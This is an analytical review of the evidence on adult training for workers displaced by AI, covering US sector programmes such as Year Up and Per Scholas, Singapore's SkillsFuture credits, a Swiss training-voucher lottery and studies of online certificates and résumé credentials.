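Project QUEST, in San Antonio, takes longer, supporting adults, mostly Hispanic women, through one to three years of full-time study at community colleges, usually for health-care jobs. Katz and colleagues report that people offered a place earned slightly less than the control group for the first two years, but 21 percent more in the sixth year and 18 percent more in the ninth. The programme spent about $10,500 per participant, not counting the colleges' own costs, and the gains probably covered this by the ninth year.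 The trial had only a few hundred participants, so its estimates are much less precise than Year Up's.

### The dispute over Year Up and Project QUEST

In November 2021 the What Works Clearinghouse, a US Department of Education service that rates evaluations, found that Year Up raised earnings only in the short term. It found that Project QUEST participants earned more college credits and industry credentials but fewer degrees, and it found no effect on their employment or earnings over any period.

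Harry Holzer, whose review of US training research appears earlier, objected in Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* that the Clearinghouse treated any result that missed the 5 percent threshold for statistical significance as no effect. It counted QUEST's results only in years three, five and seven, ignoring the gains in years six and nine. It also left out newer studies, including one that found large earnings gains from Year Up after five years and another that followed QUEST participants for eleven years.

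Later results have settled the dispute over Year Up in Holzer's favour, because a gain that lasts seven years in a large trial is not a short-term effect. QUEST is harder to judge. Holzer accepts that the Clearinghouse was right to correct some of the original statistics, which had made the results look more certain than they were. He would also relax the significance threshold to 10 percent, which the tenth- and eleventh-year gains meet. But a small trial with many follow-up years gives researchers many chances to find a significant gain by luck, and choosing the years in advance guards against this. The Clearinghouse overstated its evidence by reporting "no effect", but QUEST's gains are still less certain than Year Up's.

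### Why some sector programmes raise pay

The offer of a place in WorkAdvance raised earnings by 13 percent but the number of quarters with any earnings by only 5 percent, so working more does not explain all of the gain. Katz and colleagues found that participants had also moved into better-paid kinds of work. Two years after the draw, their occupations paid an average of $4,781 a year more than the control group's.

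That helps explain why St. Nick's had so little effect. Its participants were more likely to enter the target industry, in jobs such as pest control and environmental remediation, but employers there paid little more than employers elsewhere. Moving someone into IT was worth far more. In the Per Scholas control group, people who found IT work on their own were in occupations that paid about $48,000 on average, compared with $23,000 for the others.

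If these jobs pay so well, it is odd that employers were not already training people for them. Katz and colleagues' explanation is that firms have little incentive to pay for general training and low-paid workers often cannot afford it. A programme that fills this gap could raise pay permanently. The programmes may instead have spotted a temporary shortage, in which case the gains should fade as more people train for the same jobs. The gains lasted at least six years in WorkAdvance, which favours the first explanation, though they could still fade more slowly.

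Results from two WorkAdvance sites, Madison Strategies and Towards Employment, suggest that technical training contributes to the earnings gains, although support services might still account for most of them. Both sites at first tried to place about half of their participants in jobs before any technical training. Staff thought that this went badly and largely gave it up. The program's effect on annual earnings rose from −$923 for early entrants to $2,633 for later ones at Madison Strategies, and from $625 to $2,142 at Towards Employment.

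Results at the other two sites weaken this evidence for technical training. St. Nick's improved more than Towards Employment without any such change, and the gain at Per Scholas halved. None of these differences was statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and the two sites that made the change had gained experience in the meantime. Better evidence comes from randomized trials of several health-care programmes that combined short courses with support and early placement in low-wage jobs. The programmes produced no detectable gain in earnings over three years.

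The training may work only for the kind of people who pass the programs' applicant screening. A city that opened the same course to everyone could get a much smaller effect, and no trial has shown how much smaller. Screening cannot have created the gap between the groups, though, because the control group had passed the same screen. At Per Scholas, the control group earned only about $15,800 a year, so passing the screen was clearly not enough to secure high earnings.

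Screening may also help by giving employers a reason to trust the programme. A manager who has hired three good technicians from Per Scholas may interview a fourth who has no degree, while control-group members had no programme to introduce them. The trials' estimates combine this benefit with the effect of the training. Year Up's employers pay $16,700 per intern, so they evidently value something about the arrangement, but that could be an early look at a future employee or six months of inexpensive work.

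### What the certification adds

Programmes often present the industry certification as the main thing a trainee takes away. At Per Scholas, the offer of a place raised the share of people with a relevant credential from 8 to 54 percent. Dividing the $4,877 gain by this 46-point rise does not show that a certification is worth about $10,600 a year, because the calculation assumes that the programme affected pay through the certification alone. Trainees also took the course and received help from the placement staff, whether or not they passed the exam.

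Credentials alone cannot explain the gains in earnings. Year Up raised the share of people with a credential by 21 percentage points, less than half as much as Per Scholas, but raised earnings by a larger percentage. St. Nick's also substantially raised the share with a credential, but its participants earned no more than the control group.

A certification may still matter as one part of these programs. Employers who have never heard of Per Scholas can see from it what a trainee can do, which could make it easier to change jobs later. Katz and colleagues cite a randomized trial in Uganda in which vocational training that led to certified skills produced longer-lasting gains than equally long training inside a firm. But the certified courses also taught skills that more employers could use, so the trial doesn't show how much of the difference came from the certificate itself.

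To measure the effect of the certification itself, researchers would have to give everyone the same course and placement help, then randomly decide who could take the exam or show the result to employers. None of the sector trials did this, so they provide little support for selling the certification without the selection, teaching and introductions that came with it.

### Attempts to copy the model

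WorkAdvance was partly a test of whether sector programmes could be copied. Per Scholas already ran an established one, while Madison Strategies and Towards Employment essentially built new ones for the trial. Their weaker results could reflect inexperience or less lucrative industries, and four sites are too few to tell which mattered more.

Other attempts have also disappointed. Two Texas programmes, VIDA and Capital IDEA, followed the example of Project QUEST. VIDA helped more people earn certificates and associate degrees but had no significant effect on earnings after three years, when researchers last measured them. Holzer expects earnings to rise later, as they did at QUEST. This is plausible because people with associate degrees usually earn more. The Stochastic Parrot also lists a failed attempt to reproduce the results of CET, the Center for Employment Training in California.

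The largest recent test with a similar aim was Ready to Work, a federal grant programme that ran from 2015 to 2019. The Department of Labor funded 24 partnerships of public agencies, training providers and employers to prepare long-term unemployed people for skilled jobs in fields such as IT, health care and advanced manufacturing. *The Ready to Work Partnership Grant Evaluation* (Klerman, Herr and Martinson, 2022) reports randomized trials of four of these partnerships. The table shows the range of plausible effects on quarterly earnings 12 to 30 months after random assignment.

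| Programme | People in trial | Plausible effect per quarter (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland Tech Connection | 1,029 | −$1,955 to −$165 |
| Jewish Vocational Service, San Francisco | 993 | −$597 to +$1,617 |
| Finger Lakes Hired, Rochester | 610 | −$903 to +$817 |
| Reboot Northwest, Portland area | 980 | −$592 to +$1,162 |

None of the four had a detectable positive effect. In Maryland, people offered a place earned 11 percent less than the control group, partly because some were still in training during this period.

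These ranges are wide. An average US training programme raises earnings by about $250 a quarter, too little for the trials to have detected at a single site. The gain at Per Scholas, however, was about $1,200 a quarter, which is above the plausible range at every site except San Francisco. So the Ready to Work programmes may have helped a little, but three of the four almost certainly did not match Per Scholas.

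The programmes were not close copies, however. Many people in the control groups found similar help elsewhere. Only two programmes increased the time people spent in occupational training, by three weeks in Maryland and six in San Francisco. The economy was also improving, and staff noticed that the most employable people were finding jobs on their own and no longer applying.

Credentials increased at three of the four sites, by 10 to 22 percentage points, without a matching rise in earnings. Most of these credentials were certificates for completing a short course, and few were professional certifications. A government that judged these three programmes only by the number of certificates would have considered them successful.

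Ready to Work is especially relevant to AI because an office worker who loses a job to AI in mid-career may have more in common with its participants than with a 20-year-old at Year Up. The participants were 45 years old on average, and between 44 and 79 percent had at least a bachelor's degree, depending on the site. The comparison is imperfect because they had been unemployed for long periods, but their results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to use sector training for experienced white-collar workers.

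A programme's curriculum is easier to copy than its reputation with employers. As Work Shift reports, Roodman and Massenkoff point out that staff can need years to build relationships with employers and learn to follow local demand for skills. AEI's *Expanding Economic Opportunities Through Evidence-Based Sector Training* recommends writing down what successful programmes do, keeping close to the original model and funding it steadily. This is sensible advice, but new programmes that follow it will still have to earn employers' trust in their graduates.

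Year Up is the best evidence that expansion is possible. Arnold Ventures gives the programme its highest rating, which requires either two successful trials at different sites or one large trial across several sites. The gains were sizeable at virtually all of the eight sites, and Straight Talk on Evidence treats this as a counterexample to the view that results in one place are a poor guide to results in another. But Year Up itself ran the programme, so its success shows that an experienced organisation can open new branches, which is a different task from getting a local agency to build its own version.

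### Whether the gains still hold in IT and finance

The seventh-year results for Year Up came out in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and the WorkAdvance participants had enrolled about a decade earlier. None of these trials followed people who trained after employers began using generative AI. Per Scholas and Year Up also moved training online during the pandemic, so their teaching may differ from what the researchers tested.

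Year Up prepares people in their late teens and early twenties for entry-level work in IT and finance, fields close to those where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the widening employment gap for young workers. If employers need fewer beginners, the program's six-month internship may no longer lead to a job. But the internship could also give participants some of the practical knowledge that seems to protect experienced workers. The old trials cannot show which effect is larger.

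Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) provide the most recent evidence in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*. Using tax records for American adults from 1999 to 2025, they trained machine-learning models to predict what each trainee would have earned without the programme, based on past work, personal characteristics and place of residence. They checked the method against 37 randomized trials. Its typical error was about as large as that of the trials, and 60 percent smaller than that of older statistical methods. This makes careful matching much more credible than it looked in the studies of the 1970s programme, at least for researchers with access to such detailed records. Chetty leads an organisation that uses these methods to invest in training programmes.

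Chetty and colleagues applied the method to places and years that the trials had not covered. The effect of a single programme varied substantially by location and year, so a good result in 2012 is weak evidence about the same organisation's 2026 trainees. The largest gains came from programmes that placed more participants in the target industry, and these gains persisted after people left their first jobs.

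If the share of Year Up graduates who find work in IT or finance falls towards the share among similar people who did not attend, the earnings gains will probably shrink too, so programmes can watch this gap as an early warning. Per Scholas has adapted before, from computer repair to a wider range of IT skills, and participants gained in both periods. No trial has yet shown that it can do the same when employers are hiring fewer beginners.

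Fewer vacancies would also make the trial results harder to interpret. If a trainee gets a job that another beginner would have had, the job counts as a gain in the trial even though total employment has not changed. Katz and colleagues describe an experiment in France in which job-search help for young people displaced other job seekers where unemployment was high, but not where it was low. They argue that sector programmes largely avoid this by training people for jobs that employers struggle to fill. That assumption was reasonable for IT support in 2012 but is less safe now.

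Anthropic's summary of the review recommends rapidly expanding a leading programme for a specific group of workers and rigorously measuring the results. If that group were young people seeking office jobs, researchers could offer places to a larger share of applicants in some cities than in others. Comparing applicants who weren't offered places across the cities would show whether the trainees had gained at their expense.

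## Training credits and vouchers for all adults: Singapore and Switzerland

Training credits give every adult government money for courses and let each person decide whether to train and in what, whereas programmes like Per Scholas choose their trainees and decide what to teach them. In one kind of credit scheme, the *individual learning account*, the balance belongs to the person and stays with them when they change jobs. Singapore's SkillsFuture is probably the most complete example, but everyone in an eligible age group receives the credit, so there is no comparison group to measure its effect against. The best evidence on the effect of training credits comes from Switzerland, where the government sent training vouchers to people chosen by lottery in 2006.

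### What a Singaporean adult receives

Every Singaporean receives a $500 credit at age 25 (Singapore's amounts are in Singapore dollars). The credit never expires and can be spent on any of more than 28,000 approved courses. In the scheme's first year, people used it for courses ranging from mobile app development to bread baking, according to Connected to India's *SkillsFuture Credit scheme*. In 2020 the government added a one-off $500, which expired at the end of 2025.

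Since May 2024, citizens have also received $4,000 when they turn 40. They can spend it on a shorter list of about 7,000 courses with better job outcomes, according to *Base and Mid-Career tiers of SkillsFuture Credit*, from Singapore's Ministry of Education. The list includes diplomas and degrees. Learners only need the credit for fees that remain after ordinary subsidies, which reach 90 percent for some part-time courses. At that rate, $4,000 would pay the learner's whole share of a $40,000 course.

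For a long course, lost pay often matters more than fees. Since 2025, Singapore citizens aged 40 and over have been able to claim a monthly allowance of half their recent average income while studying full-time on eligible courses. The Ministry of Education (2025) set a minimum of $300 and a maximum of $3,000, so someone who earned $5,000 a month would get $2,500. Government guidance limits the allowance to 24 months in total. Part-time students can claim a flat $300 a month from March 2026.

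The main additions for AI came in September 2026, when Singapore launched over 200 AI courses. About 30 training providers offer them, and they range from everyday use of AI at work to advanced skills for AI-related jobs (Tan, 2026, *Singapore launches over 200 AI courses, new skills centre*). Eligible citizens aged 18 and over who attend one also get six months' free use of a premium AI tool, such as ChatGPT Plus or Google AI Pro. A 12-question online quiz assesses how ready people are for AI and recommends courses. In October the government announced that it would extend mid-career support to 140 more programmes for people moving into technology, maritime or financial jobs (CNA, 2026, *SkillsFuture mid-career support to cover 140 more training programmes*). The $4,000 credit covers these programmes from 1 December (Lianhe Zaobao, 2026).

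### Who uses the credit

About 46 percent of eligible Singaporeans had used their credit by the end of 2025. Singapore's Ministry of Education's *Breakdown of SkillsFuture Credit Utilisation by Age* (2026) gives these rates:

| Age | Share who had used their credit |
|---|---|
| 25 to 39 | 53% |
| 40 to 59 | 55% |
| 60 and above | 34% |

A year earlier the overall figure had been a little over a third. The deadline for spending the 2020 top-up explains part of the rise. Even so, only about 40 percent of eligible people used the $500 top-up before it expired, according to *Data on Profile of Persons with Forfeited SkillsFuture Credits* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Education. The ministry suggests that some of those who did not use it had training from their employers and others felt they did not need any.

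Singapore's $4,000 credit started slowly. More than 25,000 people used it in its first seven months (Tushara, *More than 25,000 S'poreans used $4,000 SkillsFuture Credit top-up*). Only 5,300 people received the full-time study allowance in 2025.

The ministry does not track use of the credit by income, and its figures on take-up by age do not cover education. An official study of an older programme, Singapore's Workforce Skills Qualifications (WSQ), does include education. The programme offers short modules that can add up to a full qualification. *Returns to Singapore Workforce Skills Qualifications (WSQ) Training*, which the trade ministry published in its economic survey for 2018, covers people who trained between 2011 and 2014. People without a secondary education made up 33 percent of those who did not train, 28 percent of those who passed a module and 18 percent of those who earned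 a full qualification.

Low-wage workers made up 38 percent of those who passed modules, compared with 25 percent of those who did not train. Singapore had been paying extra since 2010 to get low-wage workers into these courses, which probably helped.

### Pay and employment after subsidised training

Singapore's official studies find that people who take subsidised training later earn more than similar people who don't. The gains are small for short courses and larger for long ones.

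| Training | Comparison group | Difference in pay | Difference in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or more WSQ modules | Similar people who trained two years later | +0.8% | +3.5 points |
| Full WSQ qualification | Similar people who trained two years later | +5.8% | +2.6 points |
| Qualification taken after a diploma | Similar people who did not take one | +4.6% to +10.8% | Up to +8 points |
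| Work-study certificate | Similar technical-institute graduates who went straight to work | About +11% | Not given |

The WSQ employment figures cover only people who were out of work in the year they trained. The third row comes from HRD's *Singaporeans who pursued further education more likely to be employed* and the fourth from *Impact of SkillsFuture Work-Study Programme on Wage Outcomes of Participants*.

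The WSQ study reduces self-selection bias by comparing trainees with people who trained two years later, since both groups were keen enough to enrol. It matches the two groups on characteristics such as age and work history, then compares their pay one year after the first group trained.

This comparison deals with motivation better than most matched comparisons do, but the researchers compared pay in the year before the second group trained, when trainees' earnings often dip. A dip in the second group's pay would make the first group look better off even if the courses had done nothing. A small error of this kind might account for all of a 0.8 percent gain, but is less likely to account for all of a 5.8 percent gain.

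In another programme, an employer hires a job seeker for a new kind of role and then trains them for it. *Impact Evaluation of Workforce Singapore's Place-And-Train Career Conversion Programme* finds that this raised pay by 2.5 percent in the first year and by about 6 percent in the next four. Participants were hired before their training began, so the result is weak evidence about people who take a course and then look for work.

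None of these studies measures the effect of the credit. The WSQ trainees had finished their training before the credit existed, and the other studies compare people who took a course with people who did not, regardless of who paid.

The figures that SkillsFuture advertises most are weaker evidence. SkillsFuture Singapore's *More Than 1 in 2 Eligible Singaporeans Aged 30-75 Utilised SkillsFuture Credit* (2026) reports that 73 percent of trainees who answered a survey agreed to a large extent that their training had improved their work, and 67 percent credited their courses with advancing their careers. Trainees can believe this about a course that did not raise their pay, and they cannot know how their careers would have gone without it.

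The same review reports that 51 percent of the 15,000 people who completed a career transition programme found a new role or job within six months. This figure measures an actual outcome rather than opinions about a course, but it leaves out people who dropped out and does not show how many would have found work anyway.

### The Swiss voucher experiment

In January 2006 the Swiss Federal Statistical Office posted training vouchers to 2,437 adults aged 20 to 60, chosen at random from participants in the national labour force survey. The vouchers were worth 200, 750 or 1,500 francs, when a franc was worth a little less than a US dollar. Recipients could spend them on any course that started by July. Half were also offered free advice. The control group consisted of thousands of other survey participants, and neither group knew it was part of an experiment.

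Only 449 people, or 18.4 percent, redeemed their vouchers. The offer of advice made no difference. The courses they chose lasted 42 hours on average. About 40 percent were directly related to a job, 28 percent taught languages, 21 percent taught IT and only 10 percent were leisure courses.

Schwerdt, Messer and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of Adult Education Vouchers on the Labor Market*, compared the groups a year later. The vouchers had raised the share of people taking a course they paid for themselves or with the voucher by about 12 percentage points, but had no detectable effect on hourly pay or employment. The estimated effect of the offer on pay was −0.1 percent, and the team could rule out average gains of more than about 1 percent in pay and 1.3 percentage points in employment.

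Most recipients never used their vouchers, so these limits understate the uncertainty about the effect of taking a course. For people who took a course because of the voucher, the estimated effect was a 1 percent loss in pay, with a 90 percent range from a loss of about 12 percent to a gain of about 10 percent. That range includes the 0.8 percent gain from a WSQ module, so the experiment doesn't contradict it. If 12 in every 100 recipients took an extra course and each gained 0.8 percent, average pay across all recipients would rise by only 0.1 percent, which the experiment was far too small to detect. It also followed people for only a year.

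The experiment does show that a simple comparison would have been misleading. People who took courses at their own expense earned 6.8 percent more the next year than others of the same age, sex and nationality. Once the team accounted for education, earlier pay and other characteristics, the difference shrank to 1.5 percent.

Schwerdt and colleagues conclude that people with little education are the most likely to benefit from adult courses and the least likely to use a voucher. The claim about voucher use is well supported, but the claim about benefits is weaker because it rests mainly on comparisons between people who chose to take a course and people who did not. Among those who had only completed compulsory schooling, course-takers earned about 7 percent more, but the lottery estimate of the voucher's effect on this group's pay was −2.5 percent, with a wide margin of error. The best lottery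 result was a 1.5 percent rise in pay for people with vocational training, which narrowly missed even the loosest standard commonly used for statistical significance.

### Paying for courses people would have bought anyway

Someone who was about to pay for a Spanish course will use a voucher instead if they can. The government then pays for a course that the person would have taken anyway, which economists call *deadweight loss*. The learner saves money, but the voucher leads to no extra training. Records of how many people used a voucher don't show how often this happens, because they count these learners together with people who would not otherwise have taken a course.

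In *Money Matters*, Messer and Wolter (2009) used the control group from the Swiss voucher lottery to estimate how many redeemed vouchers paid for courses people would have taken anyway. The vouchers raised participation in fee-charging courses, including those paid for by employers, from about 34 to 40 percent, but 18 percent of recipients redeemed one. Messer and Wolter concluded that about 60 percent of the redeemed vouchers paid for courses people would have taken without them, although these rounded figures suggest nearer two-thirds.

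The share differed greatly by education. To see how this affects a budget, suppose a government sends a $500 voucher to 1,000 people in each of three groups, and they behave as Messer and Wolter found.

| | All adults | Compulsory schooling only | University graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vouchers redeemed | 184 | 95 | 211 |
| Would have taken a course anyway | 110 | 33 | 193 |
| New learners | 74 | 62 | 18 |
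| Public cost | $92,000 | $47,500 | $105,500 |
| Cost per new learner | $1,240 | $770 | $5,860 |

Graduates redeemed the most vouchers. Fewer than one in ten people with the least schooling used one, but the scheme brought in the most new learners from this group.

The figure for graduates is uncertain. Schwerdt and colleagues found that vouchers raised the share of graduates taking courses at their own expense by about 14 points, which seems hard to reconcile with 18 new learners per 1,000. The two teams counted different courses, and Schwerdt and colleagues could only include people who were still answering the survey in 2007. Some graduates may also have used a voucher in place of a course their employer would have funded, which would raise the number of self-funded courses without raising the total. The two working papers found no clear fall in employers' funding, but the published version,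 *The Impact of an Adult Education Voucher Program* (2012), concludes that the vouchers seemed to displace some firm-funded training.

Small vouchers may be especially wasteful. Messer and Wolter found that the 200-franc voucher did not significantly raise course-taking, although 12.6 percent of recipients redeemed it. They warn that governments that cut a voucher's value to save money may pay only for courses people would have taken anyway. The evidence for this is not conclusive, because Schwerdt and colleagues found some effect even at 200 francs.

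Singapore's free AI subscriptions raise the same problem. Someone who already pays for ChatGPT Plus can take a short course and get six months free. Human Resources Online reports that the government plans to judge the offer by take-up, patterns of use and perhaps surveys of users' confidence. None of these would show how many people would have bought a subscription anyway. The government could estimate that number by offering the subscriptions to a random half of applicants at first and counting how many of the others buy their own.

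The $4,000 credit would be easier to study, because people become eligible on their 40th birthday. Researchers could compare course-taking and later pay among citizens just over and just under 40. Some 39-year-olds will put off a course until they receive the credit, so the comparison would need to cover several years on either side of 40.

### The case for individual accounts

Messer and Wolter argue that a training account can reach people without an employer's support, including those out of work. In Switzerland, employers paid all or part of the fee for about half of the adult courses that charged one. In Singapore, 606,000 people took government-supported training in 2025. Employers sent 247,000 of them, and the other 359,000 were not sent by an employer.

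Portability matters most for people who want to leave their occupation. A claims clerk worried about AI can use a credit to prepare for other work while she still has a salary, without her employer's approval. She would qualify for the US stream for dislocated workers only after losing her job or receiving notice.

Singapore's age limits weaken this advantage for young people. People receive the opening credit at 25 and the large one at 40, so neither helps a 23-year-old who cannot find a first job.

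Few Swiss recipients chose leisure courses, which suggests that letting people choose their own training does less harm than critics fear. But it is harder to identify a course that leads to better pay than one that is job-related, and people who want to change occupation may know little about the new work or the courses that prepare people for it.

### Objections and reforms

The least educated adults often use training accounts least. In Switzerland, 9.5 percent of people with only compulsory schooling redeemed their vouchers, compared with 21.1 percent of graduates. A fee voucher doesn't replace lost wages, and Singapore's allowance replaces only half of them, which is hard to live on for someone who earned little. Singapore has added support for lower-wage workers aged 30 and over, who from March 2026 can receive up to $18,000 a year while taking long courses such as diplomas, People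 Matters reports. The Swiss results support this approach more than another credit for everyone, though it is too early to know whether it works.

Fraud can end a scheme. England opened its Individual Learning Accounts in 2000 and closed them in November 2001, after some training providers had claimed money for courses that nobody took. The Swiss experiment had tighter controls. Recipients had to send in the course organiser's invoice, the federal agency paid the recipients rather than the provider, and officials made spot checks. These controls make it harder for a provider to claim money without the learner's knowledge, but they would not stop the two from colluding.

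Course quality is harder to police than fraud, because a poor course can still be genuine. About 17 percent of claims on Singapore's basic credit in 2024 and 2025 were for online subscriptions, according to the Ministry of Education's *SkillsFuture Credit Utilisation for Online Subscription-based Learning Packages in Past Two Years* (2026). These subscriptions usually last up to a year and let people learn at their own pace, so a claim doesn't show that the person studied. Singapore responded mainly by restricting the $4,000 credit to courses with better job outcomes. The government contrasted this with the wide range of courses on which people had spent their $500 credit, Mothership (2024) reported.

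Singapore also tightened its funding rules at the end of 2025, requiring training providers to involve employers more closely in designing courses. According to SkillsFuture Singapore, the rules apply to courses in skills that people need for their current jobs. Courses in its series on emerging skills are exempt, including any on AI.

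## Online certificates: the Coursera experiment and the evidence from US résumés

Many of the online courses that people buy with training credits or their own money end in a certificate. These certificates are a type of *non-degree credential*, as are professional certifications, licences and digital badges. Two large studies have tested whether such credentials help people's careers. One is a randomized experiment with more than 800,000 people who had finished courses on Coursera, one of the largest online course platforms. The other compares workers with and without credentials across 37.7 million US résumés. Both found modest gains. But the experiment tested only the effect of displaying a certificate, and the résumé study cannot fully separate the effect of a credential from other differences between people who have one and people who don't.

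### What the Coursera experiment tested

The trials of sector programmes could not isolate the value of a certification, because trainees also received teaching and introductions to employers. *The value of non-traditional credentials in the labor market* (Athey and Palikot, 2024) came much closer, because everyone in its experiment had already finished a business or technology course and earned the certificate.

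Each month from September 2022 to March 2023, the researchers randomly chose half of the new certificate holders to receive a prompt in the Coursera app. It showed the share of learners who complete the course and let them add the certificate to their LinkedIn profile in two clicks. Learners who did not respond got one reminder. The control group could also display their certificates, but they had to copy a link and paste it into LinkedIn.

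Since both groups had taken courses, the experiment cannot show whether the courses taught anything useful or were worth the fee. It measures how much people who already have a certificate benefit from showing it. Coursera obscured this distinction when it announced the study as "highlighting the employability benefits offered by micro-credentials on Coursera."

About 40,000 participants had given Coursera their LinkedIn address. The researchers looked up these profiles in September 2023, eight to twelve months after the random draw. According to Athey and Palikot's November 2025 revision, the prompt raised the share of people reporting a new job by 1.0 percentage point, or 6 percent, from about 173 per 1,000 in the control group to 183 per 1,000 among those offered the prompt. Based on the standard error in the 2024 version, the true gain could plausibly be from 1 to 19 people per 1,000.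 The prompt also raised the share with a job related to the certificate by 1.2 points, or 9 percent.

Related jobs are a subset of all new jobs, so a larger gain in related jobs than in all new jobs implies a small fall in unrelated ones. The certificates may have steered people towards work in their field, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

A 1-point gain from an automatic message is good value. Athey and Palikot call the gains comparable to those of intensive training programmes. The average US retraining place costs about $13,000 and does raise employment by only two to three points. However, the retraining trials count whether people have a job at all, while the Coursera experiment counts new positions, including those with the same employer. A software tester whose company promotes her to manager would count as a success in the Coursera experiment but would not change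 the employment rate in a retraining trial.

### From the prompt to the certificate

Most people ignored the prompt, so the 1-point gain understates the effect of displaying a certificate on those who responded. To estimate that effect, the researchers divided the rise in jobs by the rise in sharing. In the invented lottery for office clerks, the same calculation converted the effect of an offer into the effect of attending.

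Sharing rose by 17 percent, or 2.8 percentage points, from a baseline of about 17 in every 100 learners. The body of the paper gives the percentage, and the regression tables confirm the size of the rise. The abstract of the 2024 version mistakenly gives it as 17 percentage points, and the Royal Statistical Society's *Webinar event report* repeats that figure. The mistake matters because the calculation divides by the rise in sharing.

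| Rise in sharing | Calculation | Implied gain in the chance of a new job |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 points, the correct figure | 1.0 ÷ 0.028 | 36 points |
| 17 points, the mistaken figure | 1.0 ÷ 0.17 | 6 points |
| 5.6 points, if the researchers missed half of the extra sharing | 1.0 ÷ 0.056 | 18 points |

Athey and Palikot's 2024 version uses a somewhat different statistical model for this step and estimates a gain of 24 points for any new job and 36 points for a related job. These effects are very large, given that only 17 percent of the control group found any new job, but they are also very imprecise. Dividing by 0.028 multiplies both the estimate and its error by about 36, and the 95 percent range for any new job runs from roughly zero to 50 points.

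The effect is 11 points in the revised abstract. Given a 1-point gain in jobs, an 11-point effect would correspond to a rise in sharing of about 9 points, so the revision probably measures sharing differently or uses another method. Even 11 points would be a large effect for one line on a profile. The estimate applies only to people who displayed their certificate because of the prompt. People who would have displayed it anyway may gain more or less.

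The division is valid only if the prompt affected jobs solely by getting people to display their certificates. But the first message asked, "Do you want to boost your career?", which could also have started some people looking for work or led them to improve the rest of their profile. The researchers checked the second possibility by comparing the length of the profiles, leaving out credentials and new jobs. Profiles averaged 1,362 characters in the treatment group and 1,356 in the control group, a negligible difference.

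In one monthly group the prompt barely raised sharing, and this was also the only group in which treated learners did not report more new jobs than the control group. If the prompt had mainly worked by encouraging people to look for jobs, treated learners might have reported more new jobs in that month too, though a single month is weak evidence.

A more serious problem is that the researchers counted only certificates on learners' profiles, and people can also share a certificate in a post. About 10 percent of learners had a certificate that received visits from LinkedIn but was not on their profile. If the prompt led as many people to post a certificate as to add one to their profile, the implied effect would fall by half, as the last row of the table shows.

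Comparing people who displayed a certificate with people who did not is a poor way to measure the effect of displaying one, because people who are looking for work have the most reason to do so. In one breakdown of the control group, about 35 percent of those displaying a certificate reported a new job, compared with 10 percent of the rest. About 30 percent of people in that breakdown displayed a certificate, far above the 17 percent implied elsewhere in the paper, so the breakdown seems to use a different definition.

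An experiment in South Africa is a better guide to what size of effect is believable. In *Job Search and Hiring with Two-sided Limited Information About Workseekers' Skills*, Carranza, Garlick and colleagues (2021) gave job seekers certificates showing their results on skill assessments, with the branding of a well-known assessment agency and the World Bank. Three to four months later, their employment rate was 5 percentage points, or 17 percent, higher than that of a control group, and their weekly earnings were 34 percent higher. These certificates showed how well people had done, which is more informative than proof of finishing a course. Job seekers also learned about their own strengths from them, and many changed where they applied. It would be very surprising if an online certificate had an effect five or seven times as large.

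### Who took part and how the researchers counted jobs

The experiment was open to learners who lived in a developing country or had no college degree. In the 2024 version's table of characteristics, about 85 percent of the tracked learners lived in developing countries and more than half held at least a bachelor's degree, although the revised abstract describes the participants as people from developing countries who lack degrees. The result therefore applies mostly to educated people in poorer countries, whose universities foreign employers may not recognise. It is weak evidence of what a certificate would do for an American office worker with 20 years of experience.

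Most of the certificates were also for small programmes. About 82 percent came from single courses and 16 percent from guided projects, with titles such as "Introduction to Microsoft Excel." Fewer than 3 percent came from the longer series that Coursera calls Specializations and Professional Certificates. An individual course certificate usually cost between $29 and $99. Longer programmes might have a larger effect, but the average effect provides almost no evidence about them because so few of the certificates came from them.

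The researchers defined a related job loosely, looking for technical or managerial job titles containing words such as "software", "data" or "manager". A learner with a certificate in bookkeeping who became a warehouse manager could therefore count as having found related work.

The data on these jobs come from people's own LinkedIn profiles. Someone adding a certificate might also have added a job they already had. To reduce this problem, Athey and Palikot repeated the analysis using only jobs that started at least four months after the draw. The gain was 0.6 points, or about 7 percent, with a margin of error that just includes zero. The gain in related jobs was clearer, at 11 percent. This makes it unlikely that the whole effect came from people adding jobs they already had. But people who had used LinkedIn once because of the prompt may still have been more likely to return and report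 a later job.

Agrawal, Athey and Palikot registered the experiment in *The value of online credentials in the labor market* (2022), with a plan to survey participants six months later about new jobs, promotions, internships and pay rises. That survey would have helped, but the 2024 paper reports only the LinkedIn outcomes. However, the experiment used a larger sample than the 10,000 profiles registered, which would have reliably detected only a gain of 1.6 points or more. Without the extra profiles, the 1-point gain would not have been visible.

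The learners who looked least employable seem to have gained the most. The researchers used work history and education to predict each learner's chance of finding a job without the prompt. According to the revision, the prompt raised new employment by 12 percent in the bottom third and by almost nothing in the top third. In the 2024 version, the gap between the two groups was about 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 6, so it could be chance. The difference is clearer in another of the paper's models. The revision also adds an exercise that scores résumés from 1 to 100 with and without the credential. The credential added 15 to 20 points to weak résumés and almost nothing to strong ones.

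This pattern fits signalling, in which a credential matters most when employers have little else to go on. Kässi and Lehdonvirta, in *Do Microcredentials Help New Workers Enter the Market?*, found something similar on a freelancing website. Workers who obtained a small credential won more valuable projects, though not more of them. The researchers attribute the higher earnings to clients being less uncertain about whom they were hiring, rather than to higher productivity. Experienced freelancers, who had other evidence of their ability, gained less.

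This is a reason for governments to be cautious, because some of the learners who got noticed may have taken jobs that would otherwise have gone to equally good applicants.

### Credentials on 37.7 million résumés

*The market value of non-degree credentials* (Levy Yeyati, Seyal and Henn, 2025) examines pay among US workers, and the Coursera experiment offers little evidence on either pay or US workers. The study uses résumés and professional profiles that the company Revelio Labs collected from online sources. People describe their credentials in many ways, so the researchers trained software to match 54.3 million entries to a standard list. They then compared the pay of workers with and without credentials, adjusting for differences in their characteristics and local labour markets.

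The study published by Brookings counts a credential as relevant to a job if it is unusually common among people in that occupation. Brookings gives the example of JavaScript certifications among software developers. A developer's certificate in bartending would count as irrelevant.

| Credential | Associated difference in pay |
|---|---|
| First credential, relevant to the job | +3.8% |
| First credential, not relevant to the job | +1.8% |
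| Each further relevant credential | +1.0% |
| Each further irrelevant credential | None, or a loss |
| First relevant credential, workers without a bachelor's degree | +6.8% |
| First relevant credential, workers early in their careers | About +6% |

A 3.8 percent gain on a $50,000 salary is $1,900 a year. If a $99 certificate really caused that gain, the worker would recover the fee in less than three weeks.

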